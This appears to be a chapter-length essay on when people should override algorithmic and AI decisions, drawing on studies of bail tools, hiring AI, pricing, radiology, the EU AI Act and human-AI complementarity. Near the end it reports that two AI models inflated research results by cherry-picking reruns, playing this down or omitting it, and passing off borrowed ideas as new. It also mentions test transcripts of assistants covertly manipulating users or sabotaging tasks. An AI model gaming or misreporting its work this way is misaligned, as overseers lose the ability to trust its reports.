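The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, partly to protect fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would override unfair AI systems.

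The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They measured how well the applicants would work by having them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They measured how reliably the applicants would repay a loan by lending them 100 units of play money, tripling it and letting them return as much as they liked. The play money was worth real money at the end.

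The researchers then used these results to train two kinds of AI to recommend whom to hire or lend to. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

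The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Neither had much influence. People chose the applicant the AI clearly recommended only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. But the generic AI still changed the results. The professionals slightly favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

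The professionals had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices just as much with either AI as without one, so the fair AI didn't stop people from discriminating.

The warning about discrimination gave people a good reason for a value override, but it didn't lead them to override the generic AI more often. They may have cared more about fairness than this result suggests, because the experiment paid them for picking the best performers and the generic AI was somewhat more accurate. The applicants were also strangers in a game, so nobody lost a job or a home by being rejected. But employers also reward real recruiters and lenders for results.

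Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that an employer's wishes might matter even more in practice. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues criticise policies that assume human oversight will automatically correct a biased AI.

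### Telling a value override from an excuse

A person who overrides a system because of a bad prediction can say afterwards that the decision was a matter of principle. Four questions help to distinguish such errors from overrides that were really based on different values. The table applies the questions to Virginia's judges and to the pretrial officers in Riley's study who refused to recommend bail for some charges because they feared blame.

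| Question | Leniency towards the young | Harsher sentences for Black defendants | Refusing to recommend bail to avoid blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person state the reason beforehand? | Yes, and many laws already state it | Not openly | Perhaps in private, but hardly to the court |
| Does the person apply it alike to like cases? | Mostly, at both high and low scores | No | Only to charges likely to cause an outcry |
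| Would it survive learning that the prediction is right? | Yes, if the reason is reduced blame | Not if a false belief about risk is behind it | Yes, because even an unlikely crime could bring blame |
| Does the person have the authority to apply it? | Usually at sentencing | No | No |

Stating the reason beforehand prevents people from choosing a principle to fit a decision they have already made. A judge might write, "I don't imprison thieves under 23 unless their risk of reoffending is above 40 percent." Anyone can then check the judge's decisions against that rule. People shouldn't ignore a moral problem just because they didn't foresee it, but they can write down the principle when the problem arises and apply it to the next similar case.

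Consistency is the best protection against prejudice. If a judge gives youth as the reason for leniency, young Black defendants should benefit as much as young white ones. A single case can't show whether they do, so someone has to compare many of the judge's decisions.

A supervisor can check whether a judge would still override an accurate prediction by asking, "Suppose we knew that 30 of 100 people like this would reoffend. Would you still release them?" If the judge says yes, the disagreement is about values, but if the judge answers that this defendant isn't like the others, it is a routine override. Virginia's judges could hardly have used the score to answer this question, because it only ranked defendants and didn't give each defendant's probability of reoffending.

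The authority to override depends on the decision as well as the person. A judge could properly show mercy to a 19-year-old at sentencing, but not at a bail hearing where the judge is allowed to consider only risk. Some rules don't make clear how far this authority extends. Riley reports that Virginia's manual lets pretrial officers override a recommendation if they see sufficient "aggravating/mitigating considerations", which could cover almost any moral view.

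Passing all four tests doesn't make a value good. A court in a country with unjust laws could announce that it punishes foreigners more harshly, do so consistently, accept every prediction and have full legal authority. The tests only establish that the dispute is about values, so that people can argue about those instead of accuracy.

### Changing the goal for everyone

If many people override a system for the same moral reason, it may be better to change the system's goal. Otherwise, a young defendant's sentence, for example, depends on which judge hears the case. England had to choose between individual exceptions and a new goal in August 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel school exams.

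The exams regulator, Ofqual, still had to award A-levels, which decide most university places. The government told it to keep the spread of grades similar to that of previous years. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked their students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but not the estimates. It used a school's past results and its current students' earlier exam results to calculate how many of each grade the school should get, then assigned those grades in rank order.

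When the results came out on 13 August, about 39 percent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Some complaints were about accuracy. The algorithm had no way to identify an outstanding student at a school that had never had a top grade, so such a student was unlikely to get one. But many people objected to the goal itself. The algorithm had kept national results fairly steady, as the government wanted, with A and A* grades rising only from about 25 percent of the total to about 28 percent. Critics thought it wrong to achieve this by letting a student's grade depend on how earlier students at the same school had done, and making the algorithm more accurate would not have addressed that objection.

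The government first tried to deal with the problem case by case, promising that students could appeal using their mock exam results. But schools had run their mocks in different ways, and some students hadn't taken any. Ofqual published rules for these appeals and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, the government gave every student the higher of the teacher's estimate and the algorithm's grade.

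That decision gave up the goal of keeping grades steady, and the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38 percent. Because the change applied to every student, it helped everyone whose grade the algorithm had lowered, including those whose schools would never have organised an appeal. It also caused new, widespread unfairness, because students with cautious teachers now lost out to students with generous ones. Universities suddenly had to find places for many more people.

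The public could see England's change of goal, but an organisation can also change a goal inside the software, where few people will notice. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studied a tool that US immigration officers used to decide whether to detain people. On 5 June 2017, their agency removed release from the tool's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

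Officers could still override the system, but they did so only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release someone. The share of people released fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. The officers' power to override didn't protect people from the new goal, perhaps because the officers answered to the agency that had set it.

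Virginia could have written its judges' leniency into the system by setting a more generous cutoff for defendants under 23. The score would still have predicted reoffending as well as before, and the state could have estimated how many extra crimes would result from the leniency. Removing age from the score would have been worse, because it would have made young defendants look safer than they were and hidden the expected increase in crime. A separate cutoff would also have treated young defendants alike whichever judge they faced, unless judges went on making exceptions.

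Without such a change, the tool lost influence. In the early years, judges gave an alternative punishment to between 45 and 50 percent of low-scoring defendants, but by 2017 that had fallen to between 35 and 40 percent. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the tool's novelty wore off or that judges didn't find it useful. The score counts youth heavily against defendants, which makes it less useful to judges who see youth as a reason for leniency.

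No cutoff can cover every moral reason for an exception. A judge may want to spare the only carer of a disabled child, and a rule written for that case could miss the next one, such as a dying man who wants to see his family. Overriding the system on moral grounds case by case is most useful when the circumstances are too unusual for a rule. When the same reason keeps coming up, whoever is responsible for the system should decide openly whether to make it a rule.

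## Setting rules for who may override and when

Few organisations can ban all overrides or allow all of them. A ban would force doctors to follow predictions they know are wrong, while people who can override freely usually introduce more errors than they correct. Overrides in routine cases, in novel situations and over differing values succeed or fail for different reasons, so an organisation needs a separate rule for each, which it can base on its own records.

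### Granting and withdrawing permission

Anyone who overrides the system should write down the reason before the outcome is known. Otherwise, a person whose hunch turned out well can claim to have spotted something unusual. The organisation then scores each kind of override on its own measure and uses the score to decide how much freedom people have to make it.

| Kind of override | What the person records | What the organisation measures | Reason to allow more | Reason to allow fewer |
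|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Their own forecast and any private information | Errors fixed and correct answers spoiled, weighted by cost | Fixes outweigh spoiled answers over a few hundred cases | Spoiled answers outweigh fixes |
| Novelty | The unusual fact and where to check it | Whether the fact was true and decisive, and the number of false alarms | Most of the facts hold up | False alarms cost more than the real finds save |
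| Value | The principle and the person's authority to apply it | Whether the person applies it alike to like cases | Many people share the principle, so it may belong in the system | The person applies it only to some groups |

Suppose a hospital's doctors override its automated predictions 380 times in a year, 300 times in routine cases and 80 times in novel situations. The routine overrides correct 120 errors and introduce 180, while those in novel situations correct 60 and introduce 20. Together they correct 180 errors and introduce 200. A manager who looked only at these totals might ban all overrides, which would add 20 correct answers a year, but banning only the routine ones would add 60.

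Until an organisation has its own records of overrides, it can base its rules on findings from studies elsewhere. Overrides in routine cases have a poor record, so they should need a second person's approval. Someone who knows a decisive fact that others can check should be able to act on it at once. Overrides based on different values should stay within the person's authority and pass the tests that distinguish them from excuses.

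These rules give people a reason to mislabel their overrides. If overrides in novel cases take effect immediately and those in routine cases need approval, a doctor with a hunch will be tempted to call the case novel. A supervisor can discourage this by checking a random sample of the recorded facts. The supervisor should check that the hospital letter exists and says what the doctor claimed, rather than judge the override by its outcome, because a good outcome could be luck.

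Missing outcomes are harder to deal with, but an organisation can address the problem by blocking some overrides at random and comparing the results. This is safe for a shop setting prices, but it would be hard to justify in a court, where it could mean jailing people at random.

### Blocking overrides that look bad in advance

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, ran two such experiments. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount with a bigger one. They did this for about 7 percent of prices.

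The company already had forecasts of how much of each product it would sell at different discounts, so it could estimate the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price. It could then rank the overrides by the difference before any of them took effect.

The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries, all from the worse-ranked half of overrides. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides for a random part of this group without telling the managers. Prices in that part were 30 percent higher than they would have been with the overrides, revenue was 60 percent lower and profit was 237 percent higher. The profit increase is so large partly because the products made little profit under the managers' prices, with one half of them losing money on average.

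The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treated group. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38 percent and profit didn't clearly change. Across all products, neither changed detectably. But blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to increase it, though that increase was not statistically significant.

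Managers set the same discount in every country, which helps explain the bad overrides, since a price that suits Germany may be too low for Italy. The good overrides may have worked because the algorithm had safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Huelden and colleagues think managers helped when they broke these limits in cases where the forecast also pointed to a lower price. If so, Zalando might get some of the same benefit by loosening the limits.

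Both experiments were too short to show what unsold stock would cost at the end of the season. A weakness that matters more for other organisations is that the ranking scores each override using the system's own forecast. A manager who has just learned that a jacket's zip breaks may be right to cut its price, but the cut will look like a waste of money under a forecast based on past sales. Screening of this kind suits routine overrides, but someone with a decisive new fact needs a way around it.

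### Sending uncertain cases to people

An organisation can also decide in advance which cases people will handle. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better with an AI's help when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. They used these results to work out, using only the AI's prediction, whether each X-ray should be read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction.

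Whether the AI or a radiologist should read an X-ray depended on the cost of missing a diagnosis. If a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should read nearly every X-ray. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should read about half of the X-rays, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI help if they correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

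Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this kind of rule on new participants in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They asked 2,000 members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true. Under the best rule, the AI decided alone if that probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and people decided the rest.

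| Who decided | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9 |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3 |
| AI alone | 73.3 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9 |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than automating every decision or giving people the final say on all of them. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added almost nothing, which is unsurprising because a probability near one half gives them little information.

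People add less when the AI is more accurate. The researchers estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 86.4 percent of the statements correctly. People's share of the decisions would fall from 45.5 percent to 13.9 percent, and their contribution to accuracy would fall from about two percentage points to less than half a point. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

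Organisations also have to decide how confident the AI must be before it acts alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a method that uses experts' evaluations of the AI's answers to set this threshold. The method automates as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit.

Sorting by confidence won't catch most broken-leg cases, because a formula's confidence doesn't drop when the decisive fact is missing from its inputs. People therefore need a way to remove a case from the automated group when they learn something that isn't in the system's data.

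### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person makes the decision when the two disagree. In all 10 datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The second person had to decide 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

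The procedure usually did better than AI advice even when the AI explained it, winning 11 of 16 comparisons and losing three. All three losses were on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 percent of the time. Asking a second person to break a tie is little use when people do barely better than chance.

The second person's skill matters a lot. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. When someone from the top third broke ties, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points if the first person was from the bottom third, and by 5.6 points if the first person was also from the top third. When someone from the bottom third broke ties, it did one to about three points worse than AI advice. A hospital with few senior doctors should therefore let juniors give the first opinion and save the seniors for disagreements.

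The procedure does worst when the AI is wrong. In those cases, it was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice, because both people have to spot the error. That could be dangerous in novel cases. If a patient's daughter tells a doctor that her father takes a drug missing from his file, a second doctor who sees only the file may side with the AI. The hospital can avoid this by giving the second doctor the new fact but not the first doctor's conclusion.

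The procedure was only about as accurate overall as the AI alone, so it is most useful where a person has to take part in the decision anyway. The people in the simulation answered without knowing that a colleague might overrule them. Real staff might take less care with a first opinion if they knew someone else would settle any disagreement.

### Testing whether people know something the system doesn't

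A person can have useful knowledge and still be less accurate than a formula. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows how to detect that knowledge. The paper studies 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had admitted to hospital or sent home. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates such patients using nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse.

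The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or had to be readmitted within that time. By this measure, the doctors were right about 55 percent of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60 percent and missed hardly any more of the patients who needed care. If accuracy were all that mattered, the score should decide who is admitted instead of the doctors.

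To find out whether the doctors knew anything beyond the nine facts, the researchers

1. paired patients who matched on all nine facts;
2. swapped the doctors' two decisions within each pair, or left them alone, at random;
3. counted the errors again, and repeated the shuffling 1,000 times.

If the doctors had no extra knowledge, their real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones. In most pairs a swap made no difference, usually because the doctors had admitted both patients. But in 44 of 1,000 identical pairs, the doctors had admitted only one patient, and only one turned out to need admission. They had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

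The doctors could have asked patients about blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't part of the score. Admission itself may explain some of their success, since a patient in hospital is more likely to get urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by counting readmissions, and a different specialist usually decided on the treatment. But their test doesn't account for any effect a decision has on the outcome.

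The test shows that people have extra knowledge, but not how to use it. These doctors admitted 86 percent of patients when only about 42 percent needed to be admitted, so letting them decide freely would waste many beds. The hospital might instead use the score to decide the clear cases and let doctors choose among patients with similar scores.

An organisation could also run the test on each person separately and give those who pass more freedom to override. If the system has too many inputs for any two cases to match, the organisation can pair cases with the same prediction. But the test would need a long record for each person. Even three years of data weren't enough to reliably identify most of the skilled bail judges, so testing a whole department or one type of case will often be more practical.

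### Training the system to hand over cases

A system that hands people the cases it is least confident about doesn't account for whether they are any better at those cases. Suppose an AI is equally confident about two X-rays and has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about each. Radiologists are wrong about 40 percent of X-rays like the first and 10 percent of those like the second, so only the second should go to a radiologist.

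Computer scientists call the solution learning to defer. The designers train the system on past cases that include both the correct answer and a person's decision, so it learns where people tend to do better as well as how to predict. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it should hand over a case when

chance that the system is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + cost of asking

The penalty for asking a person is on the same scale as the errors, so a penalty of 0.05 means that asking is worth it only if it reduces the chance of error by more than five percentage points.

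Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published an influential version of this method in 2020. Its weakness is that people may not behave as they did in the training data. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, the method would use the answers of people working without AI to predict that people would correctly judge 61 percent of the statements the AI rated as probably false. When people saw the AI's rating, they judged 73 percent correctly. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI's rating was certain than when it was completely uncertain.

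New staff can also have different strengths from the people whose decisions trained the system. The system learns from past cases when to hand a decision to a person, so it cannot reliably recognise new kinds of cases that it should hand over.

### How rules change people's motives

A recommendation can change a decision even when it gives the person no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges in Kentucky, who could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how risk was calculated.

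Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 percent for these defendants. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of that increase may have come from judges who had been ignoring them. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the change. Adjusting for the cases in which they had not, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

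The effect also appeared where the prediction could hardly have given judges new information. Among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with whoever designed it. The study didn't measure judges' fear of blame directly, but better information is an unlikely explanation for greater leniency towards people who were so obviously low-risk.

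An organisation that wants people to weigh harms for themselves might show them the probability without a recommendation. If it requires only people who override to explain themselves, agreeing becomes the safe choice, even for someone who can see that the system is wrong. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements too would reduce the pressure to agree and show how often people miss errors they should have caught.

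### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act limits how far organisations can block overrides. It applies to high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

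A stricter rule applies to AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't say that one person's override has to be final, so asking for a written reason or a second opinion is probably compatible with it. Zalando secretly discarded overrides in its experiments on clothes pricing, which the Act doesn't class as high-risk. Doing the same in a hiring system would be much harder to defend.

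These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts.

### When many cases are novel at once

A rule that sends unusual cases to people works only if the cases don't all arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

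Waymo's cars were programmed to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. But according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes also asked a person to confirm it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

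A small shortage of staff can quickly cause long delays. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests from cars a minute, or 40 in total. If 30 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the last will wait 15 minutes.

Answering requests one by one may not clear the road. Some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to move particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Waymo eventually directed the whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive. Afterwards, it began updating the cars' software to give them more information about regional power cuts.

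Alerts can overwhelm staff on ordinary days too. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite an evaluation of a widely used AI that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The AI raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients but missed 67 percent of those who had sepsis. Staff who get that many poor alerts may start to ignore the good ones.

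An organisation should limit how many cases the system can hand over to people, and name someone who can make one decision for all of them when the limit is reached. It also has to choose what the system does while it waits for an answer, because a loan application can usually wait an hour but a self-driving car can't safely stop in a junction.

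## Whether people still catch what highly capable AI misses

Handing unusual cases to people helps only if people do better on them than the AI. It was easy to believe that people would do better than a bail tool with nine inputs, but it is harder to believe that they would do better than a general AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose training data cover much of what people have written.

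The formula in Meehl's example could not take account of the professor's broken leg, but a language model told that he broke it this morning will give a forecast near zero. If nobody tells it, the model has only the record of Fridays and will answer about 90 percent, as the formula did. Overriding the formula required knowing that a broken leg keeps people at home and that this professor had one. AI models now have the first piece of knowledge, so a person who still wants to override them needs the second.

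### Three kinds of novelty

Anyone can check whether a case is out-of-distribution for a formula by comparing it with the table of past cases. Nobody can read through a large language model's training data to do the same, and the model can often handle new combinations of familiar things. Asking what the model lacks and whether a person has it is therefore more useful than asking whether the case is out-of-distribution.

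Some cases are new to the model but not to people. Suppose the older nurses in a mining town all recognise a certain cough, and nobody has ever written about it. Their advantage comes from experience, and it shrinks once someone writes the cases down or lets the model search the hospital's notes.

Other cases are new to everyone, such as a disease in its first week or an unsolved mathematical problem. In these cases, people can do better than the AI only by learning faster from very little evidence. Giving the model more records won't help much, because hardly any exist, but a better model may still overtake people.

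In a third kind of case, the situation is familiar but the model lacks a decisive fact. For example, a shop owner applying for a loan tells the bank's manager that her only supplier closed yesterday. Any competent model could predict the effect on the shop if it had this information. The manager's only advantage is having heard it, and better reasoning by the model won't remove that advantage.

| Kind of novelty | What a person may have | What would remove the advantage |
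|---|---|---|
| New to the model | Experience that nobody has written down | Local records, search, further training |
| New to everyone | Faster learning from little evidence | A model that learns as fast |
| A decisive fact the model can't see | The fact | Sensors, shared records, or someone telling the model |

Models will still lack some facts even when they have cameras and access to files. A few are too recent to have been recorded, and people reveal others only to someone they trust. Privacy law may also bar a court's AI from reading hospital records.

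A language model also lets people supply missing facts instead of overriding the prediction. The bail tool had no entry for a stroke, so the judge with the hospital letter could account for it only by overriding the tool. A judge using a language model can type in what the letter says and ask again. If the recommendation changes, the judge no longer needs to override it. If it doesn't, and the judge still disagrees, the disagreement is about what follows from the same facts, and people have usually been less accurate than automated predictions in such cases.

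### Adding people to stronger AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known review of people working with AI, drew 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems they tested would not now be called highly capable.

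*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes a task in which people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone. The AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people alone with 55 percent, and people with the AI's help with 69 percent. In a bird identification experiment, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. The people who knew birds could also tell when the AI was wrong.

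If that pattern holds, people will have less to add each time AI overtakes them at another task. But the review compares average accuracy, and such experiments seldom include cases unlike the AI's training data, as Liu and colleagues had complained. They also rarely let people gather information that the AI doesn't have.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model and harder questions. The researchers took 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered every question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They also collected at least three answers to each question from a pool of 420 members of the public. They dropped one source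 from the main comparison because the AI was right on 98 percent of its questions.

On the 952 questions kept for the final test, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best combination, which used people's answers when the AI seemed unsure, reached 69.3 percent. It gained about four questions over the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from luck.

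People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, so always knowing which to trust could have raised accuracy to nearly 78 percent. But by the study's figures, the AI was right and people wrong on about 28 percent, so always siding with people would have introduced about three times as many errors as it corrected. The AI's stated confidence was little help in deciding when to override it, because it was much the same for right and wrong answers.

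Xu and colleagues gave people more help on the questions where the AI was least confident, showing them its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. They improved by 17 points where the AI's own answer was right but by only five where it was wrong, and that smaller improvement could be chance.

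People and the AI performed most similarly on a set of conversations in which a tutoring assistant might secretly be trying to get someone to click a suspicious link or run hidden code. People judged 83.3 percent correctly and the AI 81.7 percent, a difference of one conversation in 60. People tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. In another set of transcripts, where an AI agent might have been sabotaging its task, people spotted things that resembled everyday fraud but did worse than the AI overall.

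The participants were members of the public, and experts might have added more, especially on the science questions. But GPT-5-mini was never OpenAI's best model, and a stronger one would make fewer errors for people to catch.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of doctors and AI models together were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. But no doctor in the study had to decide when to overrule an AI. The researchers combined separate opinions afterwards, which can work even if nobody can tell which opinion is wrong. The study therefore supports asking doctors for their own diagnosis more strongly than it supports giving them the final decision.

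### Games with no instructions

A good test of how people and AI handle novelty needs situations that neither has met before. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, built such a test and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. The games use no language and require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting.

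People could solve every game in the test, though not everyone could necessarily solve them all. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 percent. That result might have suggested a lasting human advantage.

The scoring made the gap look even wider than it was. The test squares the ratio of a baseline person's moves to the AI's, so an AI that takes ten times as many moves to finish a level scores 1 percent on it, The Decoder explains. The baseline person was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later changed this because a single unlucky choice early in a game could ruin a player's score, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

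About six months later, the gap had closed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. In a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 percent. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to R&D World. The softer baseline can't explain much of this. Even if it allowed twice as many moves, squaring the ratio would raise a score only fourfold, from below 1 percent to below 4 percent.

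*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest figure, 100 percent, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached with the same kind of memory support.

An AI's failures can also come partly from the software around it. The same Astra model scored 37 points higher when that software stopped discarding its reasoning. A supervisor who saw it fail in the standard setup might have blamed its failures entirely on an inability to handle new situations.

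The novelty of a situation is therefore no longer a good enough reason to trust a person over the AI. But new situations are easier to handle in the games than they can be elsewhere. A player sees the result of each move at once, loses only a little efficiency by making a wrong one, and can restart. A doctor facing a new disease may wait weeks to learn whether a treatment worked, and can't start over with the patient if it didn't.

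### Research nobody has done yet

Mathematics is a harder test, because its open problems are those the best human specialists have failed to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems before its release, and that it scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. A solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data, so AI can go beyond what people have already worked out. Mathematics has an advantage over medicine and law because a proof can be checked line by line, often by a computer.

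Designing experiments is closer to ordinary professional work. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight new problems in AI research. The AI under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. Sherburn then compared how much computing each model and expert needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

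AI did badly in other tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether models could reinvent a training technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the technique too recently for it to be in the training data of the two leading models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

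On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Accounting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. This can make a useless method look good, because the best of 20 identical runs typically beats the average by almost two standard deviations by luck alone. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that scored well by chance. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

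Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the published technique in their training data and still didn't match it. So making the idea work was an obstacle, not just coming up with it.

The comparison is less fair to AI than it looks, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many people who might have tried the same problem would have found this one. It also covers only one technique. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help in six days but made no substantial progress on either question. Together, the two studies cover only three research questions.

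Sherburn's results are compatible with those of the other studies. In TasteVal, someone had already chosen a problem and a way to score it, and the AI had to get the most from each experiment. The agents in those other studies also had to find an approach worth pursuing and recognise when it had failed.

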